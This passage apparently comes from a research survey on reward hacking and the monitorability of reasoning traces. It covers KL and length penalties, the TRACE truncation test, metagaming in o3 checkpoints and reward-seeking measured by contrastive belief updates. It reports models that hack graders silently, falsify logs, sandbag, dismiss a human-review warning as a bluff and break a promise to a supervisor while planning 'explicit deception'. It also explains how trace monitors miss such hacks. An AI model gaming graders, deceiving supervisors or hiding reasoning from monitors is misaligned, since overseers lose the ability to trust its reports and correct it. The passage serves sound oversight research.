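The KL penalty's limit on how much a model changes cannot fully explain the differences in misalignment, because the rate was also higher in the run that combined the penalty with a reward for faithful traces. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons openly about cheating internalizes the misbehavior more deeply, while one that memorizes a few hacks learns something narrower. If this is right, developers could face a trade-off between models that are easier to monitor and models that are less misaligned.

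The silent models may also just be better at passing the tests. Golechha and colleagues warned in March that misalignment is harder to detect in a model that does not reason openly about its goals. A model that has learned to write honest-looking traces before hacking could do the same when it has a chance to frame a colleague. Practice at writing openly about cheating could also inflate the other models' scores by giving a judge more to object to.

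The March scores don't show a consistent difference either. The 7B Olmo model scored 4.0% on the overall misalignment measure without the penalty and 4.3% with it, although the penalty had made its traces much less faithful. In a set of 32B runs with different descriptions of the hacks, the two highest scores, 8.6% and 4.9%, came from runs without a penalty. The third highest, 4.4%, came from a run with β = 0.1, the strongest penalty in the study.

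Golechha and colleagues expected a larger variety of hacks, which would be harder to memorize, to produce more misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* used more varied environments and never told the models about the hacks. As its title indicates, the models hacked without becoming egregiously misaligned. This is some evidence against the idea that memorization kept the silent models' scores low, though the two studies differ in other ways.

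### Penalties on length

Developers also have a financial reason to penalize long traces, because shorter reasoning is cheaper. A length penalty does not depend on how unusual the words are, so it need not have the same effect as a KL penalty.

Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a length penalty on correct answers. A language-model judge rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

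| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The declines are modest but still growing at the last checkpoint. The mutual-information stage recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

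*Side effects of length penalty in RL* found that disclosure of hints went up. Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on math problems without hints. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned

1 − ασ(*z*),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the response was longer than the average correct response to the same problem, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At α = 0.4, a correct response of average length earned 0.80. One that was a standard deviation shorter earned 0.89, and one that was a standard deviation longer earned 0.71.

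They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions with hints. The rate at which a model disclosed hints that had changed its answer rose roughly linearly with how much its math traces had shrunk. Short traces had disclosed hints more often all along, but this explains only part of the increase. For the strongest penalty on Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after accounting for length, and the researchers do not know why.

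An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reported the opposite, but it counted any trace with certain keywords as a disclosure. Feron and his co-author used a judge that counted a trace only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. By this measure, disclosure on the earlier paper's own checkpoints rose with the length penalty.

The results of the two length studies are compatible because they measured different things. A short trace can leave out many steps of a calculation and still include the sentence "the professor suggests B". Neither study rewarded a hack during this training, so we can only infer how a length penalty affects the disclosure of a learned exploit. It should favor a one-line statement about exiting early over 500 tokens of pretended problem solving, which is the reverse of what a KL penalty favors. It should favor an empty trace even more,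 provided the hack still works. When the model needs its reasoning, a length penalty can instead make that reasoning unreadable. In a coin-flip task described in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, it pushed the model into using ambiguous abbreviations.

### Replacement by ordinary reasoning

The effect of the KL penalty resembles compression into reflex in that the hack has to work without written reasoning. But Golechha and colleagues describe models that were still trying to solve the problem in their traces while they were learning to hack, so there may never have been written reasoning about the hack to compress. The silent traces also contain an attempt at a different solution, whereas one would expect them to be empty or noticeably shorter if the model had only removed what it didn't need.

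*Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that written and unwritten ways of earning reward compete during training, and that the style of trace that is common when training converges will persist even if the model no longer needs it. On this view, a trace that describes a hack could remain for a long time as a leftover if training has no penalty. A KL penalty creates pressure to replace it.

The result meets the broader definition of concealment because training rewarded the model for leaving the hack out of its trace. But the model need not have been trying to avoid detection, and the original runs had no trace monitor to avoid. An honest but unfamiliar method would incur the same penalty if the reference model were equally unlikely to write about it. The result is probably best described as a third process, in which ordinary reasoning replaces the description of a hack that no longer depends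 on being described.

Training with a reference model that usually describes its hacks would distinguish this account from intentional hiding. If this account is right, the same penalty should then preserve disclosure. Changing the reference model should not make a model more open if it was hiding its hacks from an overseer. UK AISI did not run this experiment.

### Relevance to commercial training

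Some of the necessary conditions exist outside the laboratory. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that the three hacks came from Anthropic's real training environments, and UK AISI's tests suggest that current models can find many known exploits without writing about them. UK AISI also reports that most open training pipelines for frontier models, including those of DeepSeek and Kimi, use a KL penalty or something close to it. It is not publicly known whether the leading American companies do.

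The strength of the penalty also matters. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* used β = 0.001, a twentieth of the value in UK AISI's main comparison. In the invented example, that value would reduce the advantage of the ordinary trace from 0.8 to 0.04, and disclosure would persist if it raised the chance of passing by just over one percentage point.

The experiments were also unusually favorable to silent hacking. The problems were almost impossible to solve honestly, the prompt explained the hacks, and the same three hacks worked on every problem. Commercial environments probably have more varied flaws, and a model would need to reason about some of them. Frontier models may also start with more faithful traces, which would make the reference model's habits less of a problem.

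Other methods could have similar effects. In on-policy distillation, a model writes text and learns to match another model's probabilities on that text, so it may learn to leave out reasoning that the other model would not write. Some developers reward or penalize the randomness of each token. UK AISI thinks most such pressures are less likely to change behavior in a particular direction, but it has not tested them.

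A company can therefore shape what its reasoning traces contain even if no grader sees them. A search for accidental graders like those in the case Redwood Research reviewed would not find a KL penalty. UK AISI wants companies that say they do not optimize the reasoning trace to also disclose such indirect pressures.

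## Cutting reasoning traces short to see whether they matter

A model may write pages of honest-looking work before a hack. Reading the trace will not show whether that work helped produce the hack. Researchers can test this by cutting the trace short, making the model answer immediately and checking whether the outcome changes. If the model earns the same reward with a tenth of its trace, it didn't need the rest to get that reward.

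Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and counted how often the model gave the same answer as with the complete trace. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* adapts the test to reward hacking as TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). The premise is that exploiting a flaw is usually easier than solving the task, so a hacking model should be able to earn its reward early in the trace.

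### From a cut trace to a score

TRACE takes a finished response, cuts its reasoning trace at several points, adds the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, and lets the model answer from there. On math problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and took the share that earned reward. On programming problems, they sampled one program at each cut and took the share of tests it passed, or gave it full marks if it exploited a flaw in the grader. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of these expected rewards plotted against the share of the trace kept.

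Here are two invented responses, both of which earn full reward with the complete trace:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 |

The area is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of the rewards at its two ends. This is 0.25 × (0.55 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) = 0.875 for response A and 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.30 for response B. The model could have stopped a quarter of the way through A and lost almost no reward, but it needed the last quarter of B.

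TRACE calls a response a hack if it scores above the model's average before reinforcement learning. If that average were 0.4, TRACE would flag A and pass B. Using this average as the threshold assumes that the starting model doesn't hack. If it already does, the threshold is too high and TRACE misses hacks.

Lanham and colleagues' test checks whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, while TRACE checks whether the reward stays the same. The difference matters when a grader accepts any negative number, as one grader in this study did. In one response, the model reasoned its way to 22 and then submitted −22. If early cuts had produced −3 and −10, the trace would seem to matter under the first test because the answer kept changing. But all of these answers earn reward, so the TRACE score would be close to 1.

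### Four planted flaws

The researchers built two flawed environments for math and two for programming:

| | Flaw in the prompt | Flaw in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer stands in front of the question, like a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Programming | The prompt includes a correct solution and asks the model not to use it | Any program containing the keyword `else` passes |

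One math prompt asked how many irregular triangles can be formed from the corners of a cube, and it began with the correct answer, "24." In its trace, the trained model first arrived at a wrong number and then seemed to correct itself. When forced to answer before this correction, it could already produce 24. In one example of this kind, the correction disappeared when the researchers removed the number from the prompt.

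The researchers labeled hacks without using the traces, so the labels have the strength of not depending on what the model disclosed. For a flaw in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted the original response as a hack if the model now failed. For a flaw in the grader, they graded the same response again with a sound grader. However, some responses labeled as hacks may be to problems the model could have solved without a hint, because the wrong hint might have misled it.

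For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the same tasks without the flaws. Most runs used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The math runs had a weak KL penalty of 0.001.

### Scores across checkpoints

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's TRACE score rose sharply when the model began to exploit the disguised answers, while the score of the model trained without them stayed flat. With GRPO, the hacking model's score rose similarly and the non-hacking model's score fell.

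By contrast, trace length and divergence from the original model changed in much the same way in both models. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later trained models on math and programming tasks with the same kinds of flaws and compared individual responses. At step 5 of math training, hacked responses averaged 1,538 characters and honest ones 1,461. At step 10, hacked responses were slightly shorter than honest ones, averaging 1,417 characters against 1,496.

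The hacked traces did not become much shorter than the honest ones, which suggests that these models did not cut their reasoning down to what the hack required. Nothing in the reward penalized unnecessary text, so the models could keep writing solutions they no longer relied on.

The rising average score is limited evidence of compression, because the average can also rise when more of the model's responses are hacks. Suppose hacked responses always score 0.9 and honest ones always score 0.3. As hacks grow from 10% to 90% of responses, the average rises from 0.36 to 0.84, even though no hack needs less reasoning than before. Compression would require the score to rise among hacked responses, but the checkpoint curves show the model's overall score.

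There was also little time for compression in the math runs. In Wang and colleagues' version, hacks made up 92% of responses by step 20. Written reasoning about the problem number would have had to appear and fade within those few updates. The programming hack spread more slowly and reached 81% by step 300. (Hints that took some calculation to decode also slowed the spread.)

### Comparison with a trace monitor

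Both studies compared TRACE with a trace monitor. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Study and task | TRACE | Trace monitor |
|---|---|---|
| *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, math | near 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, programming | 0.6 | below 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, math, early steps | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
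| Wang and colleagues, programming | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |

The figures in the first two rows are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the flaw in the prompt. The monitor's 0.7 in math came mostly from spotting logical errors, such as a calculation that led to one number and a conclusion that gave another, so it isn't evidence that the traces disclosed the hack. The score is also only slightly above the 0.67 that a detector gets by flagging everything in a set split evenly between hacks and honest responses.

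The programming result is more informative about disclosure. The prompt told the model to say it was cheating if it used the solution. A trace with such a statement would have been easy to flag, so a score below 0.1 means very few traces can have included one. The model instead wrote a plausible outline of the program it was about to copy. It was already hacking at the earliest evaluated checkpoints, so the results do not show what its traces looked like before it began hacking.

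TRACE did much worse on math in the later study, probably for at least two reasons. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* started measuring only once the hacking model earned more reward than the honest one, whereas Wang and colleagues also covered the period when hacking was still spreading. The earlier study's honest examples also included responses to prompts without a hint, where a model forced to answer early has nothing to copy.

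Hacked and honest responses are harder to separate when every prompt contains the answer. A model that has learned to use the problem number may give that answer when forced to respond early, even on a problem it would have solved properly with its full trace. TRACE may therefore be better at detecting that a model has a shortcut available than at determining whether a particular response used it.

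Wang and colleagues propose a different detector, which computes how the model's weights would change to make a given trace more likely. Hacked and honest traces tend to require different changes, so the detector uses these changes to sort responses into two groups. A reviewer (a strong language model in the experiments) then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which one contains the hacks. The detector reached an F1 of about 0.8 on programming and 0.77 at step 5 of math. Hacked traces therefore differ from honest ones in ways that a reader can miss, but this doesn't explain why they omit the hack.

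TRACE can also help developers look for a flaw they don't know about. When only about a quarter of the math problems came with a disguised answer, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what set the groups apart. It identified the number in front of the question, but failed to do so when a trace monitor had sorted the responses. This test was easier than the task a developer would face, because the published prompt stated that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning".

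### A model that stopped writing a trace

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote code without a reasoning trace when the grader accepted any program with the keyword `else`. The researchers had to leave it out of the comparison because both TRACE and a trace monitor need a trace to work.

This is the most literal case of a hack without written reasoning in any of these experiments, but it isn't clear that training compressed any reasoning about the hack. The prompt did not mention the flaw, and the researchers do not report any earlier traces where the model worked out that `else` was enough. The model may have just stopped trying to solve the programming problem after its attempts no longer affected the reward.

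Reasoning traces can also disappear when there is no exploit. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models to read several proposed solutions to a problem and give a final answer. The models' responses quickly became shorter, and their reasoning was often only the placeholder text from the instructions. Models trained to answer without reasoning were nearly as accurate.

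### Idle traces in ordinary training

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied how common this is. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 separate tasks, including small Sudokus, matrix manipulation and geometry. They based the reward on the answer and planted no exploit.

Their main measure is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. Take a trace of *T* tokens. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has only the first *k* tokens of the trace, and *p*_T the probability when it has all of them. Then

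CIR = (1/*T*) × the sum over *k* from 1 to *T* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T).

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions in which "yes" means giving that answer. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the final answer has a probability of 0.9 after every cut, CIR is 0 and the trace made no difference. If the probability is 0.1 for the first three quarters of the trace and 0.9 after that, the divergence is 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms) for three quarters of the tokens, and CIR is about 0.40.

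CIR is therefore low where TRACE would usually be high. The exceptions are cases like the −22 above, where the trace determines which negative number the model submits but not whether it passes.

CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues infer that where CIR was near zero, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to write. They checked this by training the model again to answer directly. On tasks that had ended with a low CIR and traces too vague for another model to recover the answer, the models trained to reason were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points.

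Some traces shrank in a way that looks like compression. On matrix manipulation, accuracy could improve while a general plan replaced step-by-step work. In one geometry run, the trace at first included definitions of a triangle's orthocenter, the point where its altitudes meet, and of an altitude. By the end of training, it contained only an instruction to use the orthocenter formula. Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing only the placeholder "reasoning process here" on a number puzzle called futoshiki.

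But many of the traces had mattered little even before training. Yu and colleagues examined eight tasks with a final CIR near zero, where CIR had started at only about 0.1 and dropped to about 0.05. When they first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, CIR rose to about 0.4 during the same kind of reinforcement learning. Turpin and colleagues similarly found that disclosure after training depended heavily on how much there was before.

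Outcome-based training can also make traces more important. On the hardest problems of a standard math test, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Across the 40 tasks, CIR increased reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Presumably the model could not learn these tasks without writing out the steps.

Ordinary training often produces idle traces, so finding one alongside a hack is not suspicious in itself. A hack is an easy way to earn reward, and traces tend to be idle when the task is easy.

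### Early answers on easy questions

Models often settle on answers to easy questions early, even without recent training on the task. In tests by Lanham and colleagues, the reasoning trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three easiest question sets, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar contrast in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They forced the models to answer partway through the trace and trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations. On general-knowledge questions, both methods could often identify the answer near the start of the trace, long before a monitor reading the text could. In 215 of 522 such traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually,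 especially in DeepSeek-R1, and the text revealed it at a similar pace.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that, across diverse tasks, models typically switch to a stable answer well before the trace ends, often in a single step. Stopping the trace at that point shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

This matters for TRACE because its score depends on how much the model writes after it has finished the useful part of its reasoning. Suppose an honest solution takes 300 tokens and the expected reward then jumps from 0 to 1. If the trace ends at 400 tokens, the score is 0.25. If the model keeps checking its work until token 1,200, the score is 0.75, and TRACE could flag the response as a hack.

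Training may encourage models to keep writing after they reach an answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found that early in GRPO training, successful responses already tended to contain slightly more text after the answer than unsuccessful responses to the same prompts. GRPO would then reinforce the extra text along with the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* suggests measuring the effect of overthinking on clean questions and adjusting the threshold. In its experiments, the honest models' scores stayed flat or fell, so overthinking probably does not explain why the hacking models' scores rose.

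### The same curve from different histories

Even a perfectly accurate TRACE score would leave the cause of a silent trace open. Response A, with its score of 0.875, could come from any of these invented models:

| What happened in training | What the final trace contains |
|---|---|
| The model used to write that the problem number gives the answer, then dropped the remark because it no longer helped | Ordinary algebra |
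| The model never wrote about the number, and reward strengthened a direct link from it to the answer | Ordinary algebra |
| A penalty on traces that mentioned the number taught the model to leave it out | Ordinary algebra |

The top row shows compression into reflex, the middle row shows a hack that the model never reasoned out, and the bottom row shows concealment. In each case, the model can give the answer after a quarter of its trace, so TRACE and CIR can each give all three cases the same score. Both tests measure whether the model needed the text, and none of these models did. The scores don't depend on honesty either, since a trace that opened by announcing that it would copy the problem number could also score 0.875. Lanham and colleagues point out more generally that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed can still be faithful.

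A trace may also influence the answer even when the model doesn't need it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) notes that forcing an early answer tests whether reasoning was necessary, not whether it had a causal effect. Lanham and colleagues had measured both, by cutting traces short and by inserting mistakes into them. On all eight question sets, mistakes changed the answer more than cuts did. On the easiest set, the measured effect was 0.02 for cuts and 0.07 for mistakes, on a scale where 0 means that the trace had no influence. A high TRACE score therefore doesn't prove that the model hacked independently of what it wrote in its trace.

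A low score can also be misleading. The model would not have written a demand for an immediate answer itself, and inserting one may change how it processes the task. In the smaller models that Boppana and colleagues tested, probes could predict the final answer better than forced answers could. A model may therefore have already settled on a hack but fail to produce it when interrupted.

A low score on a confirmed hack is still some evidence that the model needed its written reasoning rather than hacking by reflex. This would no longer hold if developers included the score in the reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* predicts, but does not test, that penalizing high scores would teach models to hack only after a complete trace.

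## Reasoning about graders during the training of frontier models

Most of the models in the experiments so far were small, and they exploited flaws that researchers had planted. For the most capable models, developers have published more about metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. A model that reasons about what the hidden tests will check is metagaming, even if it then solves the problem without exploiting a flaw, so a count of metagaming can include reasoning that a count of hack mentions would leave out.

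### More talk of graders in o3's training

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with reinforcement learning on capabilities before giving it any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints from part of that run. They evaluated the checkpoints on alignment tests, which give the model a chance to lie or cheat, and on hard engineering tasks.

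On the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model stated awareness of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included any alignment environments. That share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model was not just calling every task an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both sets of tasks, according to a monitor that read the traces.

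Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test called Log Falsification, the model records readings above a permitted limit and has to decide whether to falsify them. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the reasoning traces stayed about the same length.

The model also didn't get significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when researchers asked it to. It seems to have become more likely to bring up testing without becoming better at recognizing tests. A model can also keep an ability while using it less, as Beigi and colleagues' coding model could still recognize exploits after it had almost stopped using them.

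Incentives in the prompt affected whether the model talked more about evaluation over training. In Sandbagging QA, the model is told that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. The model talked about evaluation more as training on this version progressed. This increase did not appear when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. In the reversed version, doing the task well also avoids the penalty, so the model has less to reason about.

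Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments throughout this period, so the o3 figures can't be used to calculate a verbalization rate, the share of hacks that the model mentions. They do show that the model wrote more about rewards and graders as training went on, which is some evidence against the idea that outcome-based training generally removes such reasoning from traces.

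The talk also had a counterpart in behavior, because later checkpoints searched their environments more often for a grader they assumed was there.

### Words that changed meaning

A keyword count could easily have mismeasured this increase. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" rarely appeared in early checkpoints' traces, but they became more common in later ones and increasingly referred to a source of oversight or feedback outside the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for unusual vocabulary by comparing word frequencies in the traces with those in ordinary web text, but still needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

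Suppose an early checkpoint writes "watchers" 10 times per thousand responses, and 2 of those uses refer to its overseers, while a late checkpoint writes it 100 times, and 80 refer to its overseers. Counting the word would show a tenfold rise, but references to overseers have risen fortyfold. If the model has also replaced "grader" with "watchers" between the two checkpoints, a count of "grader" alone will fall.

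Counts of familiar names can also be misleading. Across the five alignment tests that the researchers examined most closely, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not always be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. A model judge that classifies text by its meaning should handle such cases better than a phrase list, but it could also interpret an unfamiliar usage too literally.

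### The late checkpoint and the released model

Safety training came after the checkpoints described above. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last of them with the o3 model that OpenAI released:

| Share of responses with | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Metagaming in Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Misconduct in Log Falsification | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Metagaming in Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
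| Metagaming in Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Misconduct in Sandbagging QA | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Impossible Coding Task gives the model a software problem it cannot solve and checks whether it claims to have solved it. Metagaming barely changed on this task but more than doubled in Sandbagging QA, where deliberate underperformance also rose.

The model almost stopped falsifying its records in Log Falsification, and two explanations fit the results equally well. Safety training may have taught the model to report honestly for the right reasons, in which case it has no need to think about a grader. Or the model may still work out that the test rewards honesty, but have learned not to write this down. In both cases the reports are honest and the traces contain little metagaming, so we can't tell from either which explanation is correct. Schoen and Nitishinskaya leave the question open and say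 they are working on ways to distinguish the two.

The results from the other two environments narrow the second explanation a little. If safety training had taught the model to stay silent about graders in general, metagaming should have fallen in all three environments. Any silence it learned must have been specific to situations like Log Falsification.

Metagaming and misconduct were also only loosely connected at the late checkpoint. If both rates come from the same responses, at least 40% of all responses involved misconduct without any metagaming that the monitor caught, and at least nine in ten of the responses with metagaming also involved misconduct. Thinking about oversight therefore did not usually make this checkpoint behave well.

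Even a trace with extensive metagaming may not explain the action that follows it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not determine the reason for a misaligned action from the late checkpoint's traces, which went back and forth between many interpretations of the same test. They found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious persona.

Penalizing metagaming directly would worsen the ambiguity, because the model could learn to stop writing about it, just as Baker and colleagues' agent stopped stating its intent to cheat. Schoen and Nitishinskaya instead use the current traces to check new detection methods while the models still write out this reasoning.

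### A number and a reward hint

The alignment tests are complicated stories, so it is hard to tell which part a model is responding to. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test run on o3's checkpoints. The model must output a number. The instructions specify one kind of number, and a separate field in the prompt suggests that an odd number will earn the reward. The "gaming rate" is the share of responses that follow the hint.

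The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3, and this remained true when the researchers reworded the instructions. It did not follow the hint when they relabeled the reward as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just reacting to any conspicuous field. The model followed hints labeled "score" or "grade" more often as training went on.

The researchers then told the model, with increasing emphasis, that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it to, but the late checkpoint still sometimes did. They also added a line saying that some percentage of responses would have to pass a check for compliance with the instructions. The model reacted somewhat to the percentage, but still sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain.

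In the last variant, the prompt included a warning that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the user's instructions. The gaming rate again stayed above zero. In some of these traces, the late checkpoint concluded that the warning was a bluff because there would be too much data for anyone to review.

The model clearly reasons about its overseers here and still writes about exploiting the reward. If it had been trying to hide its reasoning from them, it could have followed the instructions and avoided the review, or followed the hint without discussing the reviewers. This is evidence against deliberate concealment at this checkpoint, at least when the model doubts that anyone will look.

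There is little sign that the hack became a reflex, either. In one version, the researchers encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language known to be extremely hard to reason in. The late checkpoint decoded the hint step by step in its trace and then followed it. A model could hardly do this without a lot of written reasoning, so this version can't show what happens when a hack no longer needs written reasoning.

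One commenter on the post argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious lure, because taking it reveals misalignment. One of the researchers replied that training up to that point had put little pressure on the model to look aligned, so it had no reason to avoid exposure. He thought the available evidence could not show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. He also expected that when the released o3 declined to follow the hint, it was often because it recognized an alignment test, since it said so at length in its traces. He had not yet tested whether that reasoning caused the refusals.

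### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader by changing those beliefs and measuring how the model's behavior changes, so the test does not have to rely on what the model writes. The paper defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

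As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers need a case where the grader and users prefer different things. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then write code for the same tasks.

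Let *G* be the grader, *D* the other party and *f* the feature in question, here the use of comprehensions. The measure is

gap = R(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − R(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*),

where R is the share of responses with the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sides with users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignores both parties would have a gap near zero.

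The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may not believe it or may recognize that they are being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code that users supposedly preferred.

The second party is also needed because, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might infer that users want the same thing and follow the preference for the users' sake. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and started using comprehensions.

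A rate near 0% can't fall much further, and one near 100% can't rise much further, so Højmark and colleagues report most of their results as a difference in log-odds, replacing each rate R in the formula with log(R/(1 − R)).

The researchers validated the method on three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other coding tests, it still worked for the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training. The original GPT-OSS-120B already leaned toward the grader, and the training moved it toward users.

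### A growing gap across o3's checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, all from before safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three harmless choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. They averaged the gaps over 14 coding tests.

From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the gap grew in the grader's favor on all three pairings that included the grader and changed comparatively little on the others. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, the other gaps would probably have grown too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise, but smaller and less certain on two other tests, where the models may have recalled the documents less often.

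The same method can measure something more serious than coding style. In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

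| What the copy learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.75 to about 4.2. Both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than it had before, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing the two copies should largely cancel this effect. A second test, based on Log Falsification, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

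The late checkpoint often stated its choice openly in the trace. In one example, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, considered what the grader would pass, and described its plan as "explicit deception". It then made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user. The model deceived the supervisor, but its plan would have been visible to a monitor with access to the trace.

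On a separate set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of transcripts must therefore have contained such an action without stated reasoning about the grader.

The method also detects training on reward hacks. Redwood Research had trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 to hack. The hacking version of GPT-OSS-120B had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favor on the choice between comprehensions and loops, compared with 33 for the original. The gap for Kimi K2.5 rose less, from 2 to 15 points.

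But a small gap would not rule out hacking. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) points out that a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward. Such a model might keep skipping tests whatever it believed about the grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes good behavior earns reward.

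The results do not explain why the released o3 stopped writing about graders in Log Falsification, since all four checkpoints came before safety training. But they make it harder to assume that its motives were always sound, because at the end of capabilities training, the model's honesty in that environment depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

### Stated and unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

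Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders in its models' activations as well as in their traces. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 calls growing speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the model's training. In some cases from fairly early in training, the model speculated about graders even though nothing in the task mentioned grading. These were mostly computer tasks in a bare test environment. In one, the model had to schedule a social media post for a shop and wrote out a checklist of what "the grader" would probably look for.

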